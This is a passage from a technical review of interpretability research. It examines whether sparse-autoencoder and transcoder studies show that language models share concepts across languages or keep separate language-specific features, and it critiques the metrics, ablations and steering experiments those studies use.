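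"Universal" here describes how widely a feature fires, regardless of its meaning. One universal feature responds to ordinal numbers in six scripts, so it is a good candidate for a shared concept. But a feature for commas or sentence endings could also count as universal, and so could one that responds to unrelated things in different languages. Cohere Labs notes that FLORES repeats the same names and Latin-script technical terms in every translation. Features for those names and terms would look universal even if the model handled the rest of each language separately.

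Even with balanced text, language-specific features were unevenly distributed across languages. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. As a result, the original rule for identifying language-specific features assigned 752 of 941 to Irish. Giving every language the same total amount of firing before applying the rule reduced the number of language-specific features to 226, of which 93 were still Irish. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. The cause of the high Irish figures is unknown. The way the tokenizer splits words explains little of the wider variation between languages.

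Cohere Labs is also cautious about the exact figure of 76%, though it considers the dominance of universal features reliable. The researchers trained the dictionaries with an average of 64 active features per token, but the average rose to about 140 after conversion to JumpReLU thresholds. Some of the extra features fire weakly in many languages, which pushes them into the universal category. The researchers did not test other cutoffs for the categories. The training text also lacked six African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Zulu.

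The dictionary size gives another reason for caution. In balanced text, each of $N$ languages supplies only $1/N$ of the tokens. By the same threshold of about $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of live features, a per-language variant becomes likely only when its concept has a frequency of about $N/M$ *within that language*. Assuming that all features are live, this gives:

| Dictionary | Features | Languages | A per-language variant becomes likely if the concept occurs at least once in |
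|---|---|---|---|
| English-only, Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 1 | 33,000 tokens |
| 21-language, Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 21 | 1,600 tokens |
| Tiny Aya | 16,384 | 61 | 270 tokens |

In Tiny Aya's dictionary, only very frequent words and grammatical patterns would be common enough to get a separate feature for each language. A bridge, or even a fairly ordinary noun, would be too rare. Even if the model had 61 slightly different directions for the same noun, the dictionary would have room for at most one general feature covering all of them. The threshold comes from a different model and is only a rough guide, but a balanced mix of many languages clearly favors shared features when the dictionary is small.

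Between 76% and 79% of features were universal in each of the four versions of Tiny Aya, which suggests that regional training did not change the share much. But all four dictionaries were the same size and were trained on the same language mix, so these results don't show whether the share would hold with 131,000 features or with mostly English text.

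## How far do reports of shared features survive these objections?

Any published count of shared features depends partly on the dictionary used, including the count of shared grammatical features by Brinkmann and colleagues. They studied two models of similar size: Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

### Grammar in 23 languages

The researchers took sentences in Aya's 23 languages and kept the grammatical concepts that linguists had annotated in at least six of those languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the activations at layer 16, the middle layer, summed over the input tokens. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's answer. This method multiplies the change in a feature's value by the slope of the probe's score with respect to that feature,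 which they averaged over ten steps between the two values. It is faster than the exact method, which replaces one feature's value at a time and reruns the model. A few features had most of the effect, so the researchers kept the 32 most influential for each concept and language.

According to their appendix, the SAEs are Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, so that the L1 penalty doesn't shrink the strengths. Each has 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the activation vector. The researchers trained both on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English collection. They list a penalty weight of 0.505 but no L0, so readers can't tell whether the dictionaries were sparse enough to encourage splitting.

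The overlap between languages reached 50% for some concepts. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so for two languages 50% means that about 21 of the 32 features on each list match. Two random lists from a dictionary of this size would share 0.03 features on average, so chance can't explain the result.

However, 50% overlap doesn't mean that the model shares half of its grammar. Suppose a model handles plurals identically in two languages, and the probe relies on 32 components of the activation. If the dictionary splits $s$ of these by language, each language's list contains $32 - s$ shared features and $s$ language-specific ones, and the overlap is $(32-s)/(32+s)$.

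| Components split by language | Overlap between the two lists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 11 | 49% |
| 16 | 33% |

Splitting a third of the components is enough to produce the 50% figure, even in a model that shares every component across languages. Absorption would have a similar effect, because the general feature would be missing from a language's feature list if a narrower feature had replaced it there.

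English-heavy training text has the opposite effect: it can make a feature look shared when the model has a separate direction for each language. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, a concept tends to get its own feature if it occurs about once in 33,000 tokens. If one Turkish token in ten is part of a plural, Turkish plurals reach that frequency once Turkish makes up about 0.03% of the training text. But if there is already a shared plural feature, and the Turkish and English plural directions have a cosine of 0.9, a separate Turkish feature would have to be about twenty times as common to be worth adding. Until Turkish made up about 0.6% of the text, the dictionary would use one plural feature for both languages even if the model had two directions. A high overlap between two languages that are rare in The Pile is therefore weaker evidence of sharing than the same overlap between two common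 ones.

The researchers also checked how well the Llama dictionary worked outside English. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained, on a scale where 0 means setting the activations to zero and 1 means the original model.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
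| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

The French score is evidence for sharing, since a dictionary trained mainly on English reconstructs French as well as it does English. In Chinese, the reconstruction loses 19% of the model's predictive ability, against 7% in English. Whatever the reconstruction misses can't appear among the top 32 features. If that includes directions used only for Chinese, the Chinese lists will overstate how much the model shares between languages.

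This also weakens the paper's inference that a large model may not need balanced training text to form multilingual representations. Brinkmann and colleagues base it on the similar overlap in Llama and Aya for most concepts, but they trained Aya's dictionary on The Pile too. If Aya has more language-specific directions than Llama, its dictionary had little text from which to learn them. Repeating the count on the paired English-only and 21-language dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B would show how much the dictionary's training text affects the overlap.

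Feature 22860, which is influential in all 15 languages that mark gender, is more robust. Splitting and absorption remove languages from a feature's list, so they can't explain why this feature's list includes all 15. The more serious worry is that such a feature is too general. The probe reads a sum over tokens, so a feature that fires on every word would track input length. Longer inputs are more likely to contain any given grammatical form, so that feature would influence the probes for nearly every concept. The researchers found that the multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as masculine and plural, overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so very general features probably account for a small part of the result. The overlap was 40.6% for masculine and singular, which many languages mark with the same word, as French does with "il".

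### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues call a feature multilingual if it is in the top 32 for at least two languages. This is a loose definition, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet it. Most features were influential in few languages, and a small number were influential in nearly all.

They tested whether the low threshold mattered by ablating different groups of features and measuring the probes' accuracy. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama lowered average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the top quarter, ranked by number of languages and strength of effect, lowered it to 64%. Ablating the other three quarters as well, including the features that barely qualified, lowered accuracy by only three more points.

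This result answers part of the objection from splitting. If English and French each had strong plural features of their own, those features would remain after the ablation and the probes would still work. Absorption would also leave a working detector in the narrower feature. But reported accuracy fell to near chance across languages, so at this dictionary size the language-specific features didn't carry enough information about the concept for the probes to work.

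Comparing the effects of ablating multilingual and language-specific features isn't quite fair, though, because it partly compares strong features with weak ones. A feature that ranks in the top 32 in many languages is usually strong, while a weaker feature can look specific to one language only because it misses the cutoff in the others.

A probe can also lose accuracy while the concept remains in the activations, because the researchers trained the probes on intact activations. Suppose a probe classifies a sentence as plural when its score is above zero, and gives plural sentences a score of 1 and singular ones −1. If a feature contributes 3 to the score of plural sentences and 2 to the score of singular ones, removing it changes the scores to −2 and −3. The probe then classifies every sentence as singular and its accuracy falls to 50%, although a new probe could still tell the two groups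 apart. So the experiment shows that these probes depend on shared features, but leaves open whether the model has additional, language-specific directions for the same concept.

According to the project page for *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), the ablation reduces the model's own ability to predict properties such as subject-verb agreement. The paper itself reports the accuracy of the probes, which is a weaker result because a feature can affect a probe's accuracy without affecting what the model writes.

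### Changing a translation with one feature

The steering experiment does test the model's output. The researchers chose by hand one multilingual feature each for tense, number and gender, and changed it while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They left gender out for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. At each generation step, they set the feature, on the last token only, to a multiple of its highest value in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

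To score each intervention, they ran the finished translation through the model again without intervening and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. Each setting used 64 sentences. Intervening on one feature was often enough to change the label, but for some concepts it often wasn't. The labels for other concepts rarely changed, so the edits were fairly specific.

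Of the paper's findings, this steering result depends least on the dictionary. Absorption can't undermine it, because absorption affects when a feature fires, while steering sets the feature's value directly, without the encoder. Splitting isn't a problem either. If a direction changes tense in both German and Turkish output, the later layers must use it similarly in both languages, however many other tense features the dictionary contains.

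But the experiment covers four languages, three of them closely related. It also relies on values outside the normal range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some of the same edits failed on more natural sentences from an earlier version of the FLORES collection, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. One direction can therefore influence several languages without being equally important in each, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary text.

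### Models that learned from less and less English

Brinkmann and colleagues studied existing models. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own, so that they could vary the mix of languages in the training text while keeping the dictionary settings the same. They trained four GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained on equal parts of those four languages, without English. All the models used a tokenizer that the researchers had trained on equal amounts of each language.

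The dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the same vector it receives, while a transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP step and predicts what the step will output. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and of every later one. If $h_\ell$ is the vector entering the MLP at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths and the predicted output of layer $\ell'$ are

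$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has one encoder but several decoder directions, one for each layer it can write to. This design makes it easier to trace how features influence one another, but it doesn't remove the incentive to split by language, because training still penalizes active features.

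### What the entropy score measures

Harrasse and colleagues count the 16-token sequences in each language on which a feature fires at least once. If $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of those sequences, the multilingual score is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

The following examples show how it behaves.

| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
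|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires equally often in all five | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Silent in Arabic | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.86 |
| Fires mostly in English | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.76 |
| English and French only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Arabic only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |

A feature that never fires in Arabic scores higher than one that fires in every language but more in English. Smaller gaps barely lower the score. A feature that misses 30% of the cases in one language, about the worst rate in the Serbian study, would still score 0.99.

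Like Cohere Labs' "universal" category, the score ignores meaning, so a feature for commas would get close to 1.

### A peak in the middle layers

For each layer, the researchers averaged the features' scores, weighting each by how often the feature fires. The average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. They call this pattern "U-shaped", although it is an inverted U. It appeared in every 12-layer model, and they report the same behavior in Llama 3.2 1B. The model trained without English also followed this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

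The dictionary settings can't easily explain this pattern, because every layer had the same number of features, the same sparsity penalty and the same balanced text. Something about the model must differ between the middle layers and the first and last layers. The pattern also appears in the no-English model, so it doesn't require English as a central language.

The similarity between the language mixes is harder to interpret. The models may organize languages in the same way whatever text they are trained on, or five dictionaries with the same settings may produce similar scores for models that differ. Harrasse and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". They also trained four-layer models on simple stories, and these had similar scores at every layer.

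### What weighting by firing rate hides

If the weights are normalized, the weighted average is the average score per firing, not per feature. Suppose a layer has 10 fully shared features that each fire on 10% of tokens, and 1,000 features that each respond to only one language and fire on one token in 10,000. Together the shared features fire ten times as often as the others, so the layer scores 0.91, even though 99% of its features are specific to one language. We would expect specific concepts, such as landmarks, to be among those rare features.

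The weighting can also exaggerate the fall near the output. In the final layers, the researchers found a few features that fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language and look like language-identity features. Suppose ten features are active on each token and all the concept features are fully shared. The layer scores 0.9 if one of the ten marks the language, and 0.6 if four do. A layer could therefore share every concept and still score low because it also encodes which language to write in.

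Absorption would also lower the average. Suppose a layer's features all fire equally often in the five languages, and Arabic variants then fire in their place on all Arabic text. Four fifths of the firings now come from general features with a score of 0.86, and one fifth from Arabic features with a score of 0, so the average drops from 1.00 to 0.69 even though the model has not changed.

### Two versions of the score and a very sparse dictionary

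The appendices list 24,576 features per layer for the 12-layer models. The researchers stopped training once L0 was below 10 and the transcoder explained more than 70% of the variance. With so few active features, the sparsity penalty strongly favors features that combine a concept with a language. High scores in the middle layers are more convincing because they appeared despite this pressure.

The dictionary's size favors shared features, but less than in Cohere Labs' dictionary for 61 languages. With five languages and 24,576 features, a language-specific feature for a concept becomes likely if the concept occurs at least about once in 4,900 tokens of that language, assuming that all the features are live. Common words and grammatical patterns could have a separate feature in each language, while most names and specialized terms would have to share one across languages or have none.

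Harrasse and colleagues report a symptom of this limit. They computed the multilingual score both over a large balanced sample and over only the 100 sequences on which each feature fired most strongly. The scores differed most in the earliest layers, where most features respond to a single token. The researchers suggest that some of these features also fire on unrelated tokens because a limited number of features has to cover several languages. A feature that mainly detects one Arabic word but fires weakly on some Chinese and German words gets a high score over the large sample and a low score over its 100 strongest sequences.

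Unlike the first version, which tends to overstate sharing, the second tends to understate it. If a shared feature fires equally often in all five languages but a little more strongly in English, most of the 100 strongest sequences could be English, and the feature would look specific to English. The second version's curve was lower throughout, but both curves rose in the middle layers and fell afterward, so their shape is more believable than their height.

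Weak activations may also explain why the score jumped at the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers suspect that training left some features active at very small values, which hardly affect the reconstruction but have a large effect on the score. Limited GPU memory also kept the Llama dictionary to only about four times as many features as the vector has entries, compared with 32 times for the GPT-2-style models. The Llama result supports the pattern less strongly than the results from the smaller models do.

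One set of figures in the appendix can't support the paper's claim that other languages converge on English as its share of the training text grows. The researchers define a feature as specific to a language if it fires on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences on which it fires are in that language. They report that 77% to 89% of the features specific to one language are also specific to another. But a feature can meet this definition for two languages only if each accounts for exactly half of its sequences, so the overlap should be close to zero and the figures must measure something else.

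### When the model gets the answer wrong

The same study also traced individual predictions with attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the next word. For content words, such as the one that completes "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features with high multilingual scores in all five languages. For function words, such as the one that follows "It was a piece", the groups were mostly specific to one language.

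The model may share the concept of "seasons" across languages but not the preposition, because a preposition depends more on the grammar of its language. But a dictionary would produce a similar contrast even if the model shared both, because splitting a very common grammatical concept lowers the training loss more than splitting a rare one. The study used only one dictionary size, so it can't separate these explanations.

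An Arabic example is more informative. The researchers asked for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features related to men and women was active in most languages but missing in Arabic, where the model answered incorrectly. Absorption could make a shared feature inactive in Arabic, but it is a fault of the dictionary and wouldn't change the model's answer. The wrong answer suggests that the model itself didn't activate the concept strongly enough. When the researchers added the missing group's directions to the activations, the model answered correctly, so the later layers could use the shared concept in Arabic once it was present. However, they chose how strongly to add the directions by trying a range of values, so the result is limited evidence about the model's normal behavior.

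### Does a larger model share more?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that when the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active. A concept of largeness followed, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

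The summary also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, and concludes that sharing increases with scale. It doesn't give the size or L0 of either dictionary, and the ratio is hard to interpret without them. Suppose both models represent 100 concepts and share all of them between English, French and Chinese. If the smaller model's dictionary splits 50 of the concepts into one feature per language, 50 of its 200 features are shared, or 25%. If the larger model's dictionary splits only 20, 80 of its 140 features are shared, or 57%. The larger model's proportion is more than twice the smaller model's, even though both models share all 100 concepts.

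The smaller model's dictionary could be more finely split if it had more room relative to the number of concepts it had to cover. A larger model probably represents more concepts, so even a dictionary of 30 million features might have less capacity left for variants. If instead the larger model's dictionary was more finely split, the true difference would be greater than the reported one. Repeating the comparison at several dictionary sizes for each model would show whether the ratio holds.

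The four-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues lacked the peak in the middle layers, which fits the idea that sharing depends on scale. But they were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, so depth isn't the only difference.

Interventions are better evidence here too. According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers could separately replace the operation (antonym with synonym), the word ("small" with "hot") or the language. Each swap reportedly needed about the same strength in every language, roughly four times the normal activation for the synonym swap. If so, these features matter about equally in each language, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the intervention strength by language.

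Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist. The "small" example therefore shows that features are shared for one kind of question, but not how common this sharing is.

### Slang in three languages

Grammar and antonyms are concepts that most languages have in a similar form, while slang varies much more between cultures. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for shared slang features in Gemma 2 9B using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 features. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire", and ranked features in each language by how much more often they activated on the slang use. At layer 20, 10 features were in the top 100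 for all three languages, 30 were in the top 100 for two, and 210 for only one. Over 10,000 shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7.

The 10 shared features are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the 210 others don't show that slang is mostly language-specific. Five words supplied 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples, so a feature for the slang sense of one Hebrew word could easily make the Hebrew top 100 and look like a Hebrew slang feature, even if the model had no separate concept of Hebrew slang. The dictionary is also large enough for considerable splitting, and the study used only one dictionary size.

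Steering again gave the more dependable result. The researchers averaged the decoder directions of the 10 shared features and added the average to the model's activations while it completed sentences. Stronger steering made the text less formal in all three languages and in six others that they hadn't used to find the features, including Japanese, Georgian and Amharic. Random sets of 10 features had almost no effect in the two languages tested. About 10% of the completions switched to another language, usually English, so the shared direction may be partly tied to English. Another language model scored the formality, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62 over four languages), so the size of the effect in Georgian or Amharic is uncertain.

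## Are language-specific features evidence that the model separates languages?

Researchers have found many features that fire in only one language. These features can be evidence that a model separates its languages if they are per-language variants of a concept. Language-identity features are not such evidence, because even a model that shares every concept needs them.

### Ranking features by average strength

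Deng and colleagues used ten languages from FLORES: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, choosing the second-lowest L0 available at each layer, and Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. For each feature $s$ and language $L$, they computed a "monolinguality" score:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

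Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on text in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the mean of its averages in the other nine languages. They calculated the score on the first 100 sentences in each language and treated the top-ranked features as language-specific. In most languages one feature scored far above the rest, and in some the second-ranked feature also scored highly.

The table applies the measure to five invented features, each of which fires at a strength of 10.

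| Feature | Where it fires | Average in French | Average in the other nine | Score for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French marker | 80% of French tokens | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| French and Spanish marker | 80% of French and Spanish tokens | 8 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| French plural variant | 10% of French tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French bridge variant | 1 in 10,000 French tokens | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Shared plural feature | 10% of tokens in all ten languages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

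The ranking favors features that fire almost constantly, so language-identity features will top the list whatever else the dictionary contains. A dictionary with thousands of French variants and one with none could have the same top two features. Shared features score zero, so the list doesn't show how many there are. A hundred sentences contain only a few thousand tokens, so most specific concepts never appear in them.

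The measure also penalizes a feature only slightly for firing in a second language. A feature that fires as much in Spanish as in French loses only a ninth of its French score, so it can outrank a feature that fires in French alone but a little more weakly.

### A French noun in a Spanish sentence

To test whether these features respond to individual words or to their context, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun. They then swapped the noun for its equivalent in other languages, so an English sentence about a museum visit might end in "galería" instead of "gallery". They measured the features on the noun, with and without the rest of the sentence.

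Putting Spanish text before French and Korean nouns made the Spanish feature fire more strongly on them, though less strongly than on Spanish nouns. It also weakened the French feature on French nouns and the Korean feature on Korean nouns. Both effects were larger in deeper layers and larger for French than for Korean. Deng and colleagues suggest that French nouns changed more because French resembles Spanish. The writing system could also explain the difference, because a Korean noun is recognizable as Korean from its script, even without context.

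The noun has the same meaning in either setting, but its language features change with the surrounding text. The Spanish feature also became stronger on nouns with different meanings, so it can't be a variant of any one concept. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if the model marks the current language separately from each word's meaning.

### Selective damage is what a sharing model would show too

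Deng and colleagues then removed the top two features for each language. They used directional ablation, which subtracts from the activation $x$ everything that lies along the feature's unit-length decoder direction $\hat{d}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

This removes the direction whether or not the feature fired, so absorption can't hide its effect. The model's prediction loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, and the amount varied widely between layers. They conclude that the ablation can remove the model's ability in one language only.

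A model that shares all its concepts should show the same pattern. Suppose such a model predicts that the next word means "bridge" and uses a French marker to choose "pont". If the marker disappears and the model spreads its probability evenly over the word for "bridge" in ten languages, its loss on that token rises by $\ln 10$, about 2.3, even though it still has the right concept. Its Spanish predictions don't change, because the Spanish marker is intact. A model with entirely separate French machinery would also get worse only in French, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two models.

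The features are still useful as detectors. Deng and colleagues used them to control a steering vector, adding it only on tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. When they tried to make Gemma 2 9B continue a text in Spanish, this raised the success rate from 82% with plain steering to 96%. For Chinese in Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 85% to 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the feature-controlled method changed three layers and plain steering changed only one.

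### Are the French features pieces of one feature?

In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one separately. Deng and colleagues call this synergy between the features of one language. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effect of ablating both was about equal to the sum of the separate effects.

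A dictionary could produce several French features by splitting a single French marker. But if two of these features pointed in nearly the same direction, ablating one would remove most of the other. At a cosine of 0.9, removing the first direction leaves only $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, of the second feature's strength along its own direction. The second ablation would add little, so the joint effect would be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, the opposite of synergy.

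Synergy is easier to explain if the two directions are quite different and either one is nearly enough to keep the model writing French. Suppose each supplies half of the French signal, and later layers choose French words as long as 40% of it remains. Ablating one feature leaves 50% of the signal and changes almost nothing, while ablating both removes it all and sharply raises the loss. The two features could still be pieces of one marker that the dictionary divided into dissimilar parts, or they could be two markers that carry overlapping information.

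In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second French feature is also among the top two for Spanish. There, the two features seem more likely to be one for French and one for Romance languages than two halves of a split French feature. That also fits the larger effect on Spanish when the French features were removed. In the other layers, it is unclear which explanation is right. Deng and colleagues report neither the cosine between the two features nor how often they fire on the same token. Pieces of a split feature usually fire on different tokens, while a French feature and a Romance feature should fire together.

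Andrylie and colleagues found that features specific to one language in Llama 3.2 1B tended to fire on the same tokens, and that the activation strengths of some were moderately to highly correlated. This hints that several markers work together, although some of the pairs may come from different layers, and a dictionary can't have split one feature between the two features in such a pair.

### Counting how often a feature fires

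The method that Andrylie and colleagues use, SAE-LAPE, ignores how strongly a feature fires. For each of 15 languages, it computes the share $p^k$ of tokens on which the feature is active, rescales the shares so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p'^{k} \ln p'^{k}$$

The entropy is low when a feature fires mostly in a few languages. The method keeps only features that fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in nearly all of its examples. It then assigns each feature to every language where the feature fires at least half as often as in its top language. A feature is language-specific if it is assigned to only one language. This definition is loose, because a feature that fires on 40% of Portuguese tokens and 19% of Spanish tokens counts as Portuguese only.

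A feature can fire most often in one language but most strongly in another. If a feature fires at a strength of 1 on 20% of Turkish tokens and at 15 on 2% of Spanish tokens, SAE-LAPE classifies it as Turkish. Its average activation is 0.2 in Turkish and 0.3 in Spanish, so the mean-difference measure would rank it higher for Spanish. Andrylie and colleagues found real features of this kind. Feature 97688 at layer 10 is classified as Turkish, but it activated most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A "Japanese" feature at layer 8 responded strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words. Both features may serve several unrelated purposes.

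The method found 540 language-specific features among about two million in the dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. These dictionaries reconstruct the output of each MLP step, so the pattern suggests that later layers write more information about language into the residual stream. A model has to choose words in a particular language in those layers, even if all its concepts are shared. The 503 shared features don't measure how many concepts are shared, because the 10% threshold excludes nearly all features for specific concepts.

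### Identifying a language and disrupting it

Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text, by counting how often each language's features fired and choosing the language with the highest total. On 15 languages from the WiLI-2018 dataset, this was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard text classifier, for Llama 3.2 1B, and more uneven for the Gemma 2 models. One German sentence about a Russian chess player was classified as Russian because her name triggered Russian features in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The Llama dictionaries also had twice as many Russian features as German ones, which may have contributed to the error. The classifier shows that the model's activations contain information about the language of the text, which any model that writes in several languages would need.

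The researchers also intervened on all of a language's features at once, in every layer. At every token, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of each feature's maximum activation, using a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the feature. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Suppressing the Portuguese features with $\alpha = -0.1$ raised perplexity on Portuguese from about 28 to over 500, but raised perplexity on Spanish by only 5. Activating them with $\alpha = 0.1$ hardly changed perplexity on Portuguese but raised it by 323 on Spanish.

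The second result shows the marker affecting the model's predictions, since a push toward Portuguese does no harm on Portuguese text but makes the model expect the wrong words in Spanish. The size of the effect varied greatly, though, and suppressing the German features by the same amount raised perplexity on German by only 2. The method subtracts a fixed amount even where a feature isn't firing, so the damage depends partly on how many features a language has and how large their maximum activations are.

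XWinograd, a reasoning test, gives a better idea of how language markers relate to meaning. The model chooses between two readings of a sentence, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the Japanese features in every layer with $\alpha = -0.2$, accuracy on the English test fell from 81% to 52%, so the intervention was much less language-specific than the perplexity results suggest. When they restricted it to layers 3 to 13, English accuracy stayed at 81%, and most other changes were small. Suppressing the Portuguese features lowered Portuguese accuracy from 66% to 60%, but suppressing the Japanese features raised Japanese accuracy slightly.

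If the middle layers reasoned separately in each language, suppressing one language's features there should have lowered the score in that language more than it did. This result is weak support for shared processing, because the suppression may have been too mild at those layers to disrupt anything.

### Fewer than five features per language

The methods so far compare languages with one another. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) finds language features from text in a single language. The method takes about 100 sentences in one language, for example Polish, and pairs each with a string of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, similar in length to the sentence. It lists the features that fire in every Polish sentence, then removes any that also fire in every random string, assuming these respond to punctuation, spacing or text in general.

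In Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, this filter removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language. Wong and colleagues tested English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese in detail. Each language's top feature fired strongly in that language and hardly at all in the other four, except for English, whose top feature was nearly inactive. Ablating the top two features for any language other than English raised the loss on text in that language, generally more in later layers, and barely affected the loss on the other languages. Ablating the English features barely changed the loss, even on English text.

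The method finds features that mark text as Polish, and there seem to be few of these. A Polish variant of "bridge" would fail the first step because it doesn't fire in every sentence, so the count doesn't mean that Llama has fewer than five Polish features overall.

Steering with language-specific features can control which language a model writes in. Wong and colleagues prompted the models to translate an English sentence without naming the target language, and set the language by adding the features' combined direction to the activations. Even a single feature worked well on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over twelve languages, the product of language accuracy and translation quality was 23.4, compared with 22.2 for the difference between two languages' average activations, a method that needs no dictionary. Naming the language in the prompt scored 34.7. The features largely failed for Vietnamese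 and Dutch, where Llama wrote in the right language only about 13% of the time. A direction that can replace the word "Polish" in an instruction must be a language marker, but the result doesn't show whether the meaning being translated has a shared representation.

### Why English has the fewest

English had the fewest language-specific features in LangFIR and in SAE-LAPE's results for the Gemma 2 models. Deng and colleagues left English out of most of their analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages. Wong and colleagues attribute their result to the model. Earlier work suggests that English-centered models map other languages onto concepts close to English in their middle layers. If so, general concepts might be so entangled with English that an SAE can't isolate a separate English direction.

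The dictionary could produce the same result. Llama Scope was trained mainly on English text, so its fixed offset could take the place of an English feature. All the English results above come from dictionaries trained mostly on English, so their agreement doesn't favor either explanation.

In SAE-LAPE's count for Llama 3.2 1B, the five main languages of the dictionary's training text had the fewest language-specific features, which gives the dictionary explanation some support. Meta officially supports those five languages in the model, but it also supports Portuguese, Hindi and Thai, which all had more. An English default in the model would explain the low count for English but not the low counts for German and Italian.

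LangFIR's filter might also remove English features. Suppose an English marker fires on 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary, because many of them are English words or parts of words. It would then have about a 99.8% chance of firing at least once in every one of the 100 random 30-token strings, so the method would discard it as a general feature. A Polish marker that fires on 1% of the vocabulary would fire in only about a quarter of the strings, so the method would keep it. Wong and colleagues found that the features outside their language-specific sets fired somewhat more strongly on English than on other languages, which is consistent with the filter discarding an English marker.

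Researchers could test the model without a dictionary by subtracting the average activation in other languages from the average in English and ablating the resulting direction. If this damaged only the model's English, the model would have an English marker that these methods missed. If it had little effect, it would be more plausible that English is the model's default.

### From separate languages to shared ones during training

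In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied how sharing between languages develops in the llm-jp models, five models of 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters trained mostly on English and Japanese text. They trained a new TopK dictionary with 32,768 features and an L0 of 32 for every layer of each model, and for checkpoints from different points in training. The dictionaries' training text was half English and half Japanese Wikipedia.

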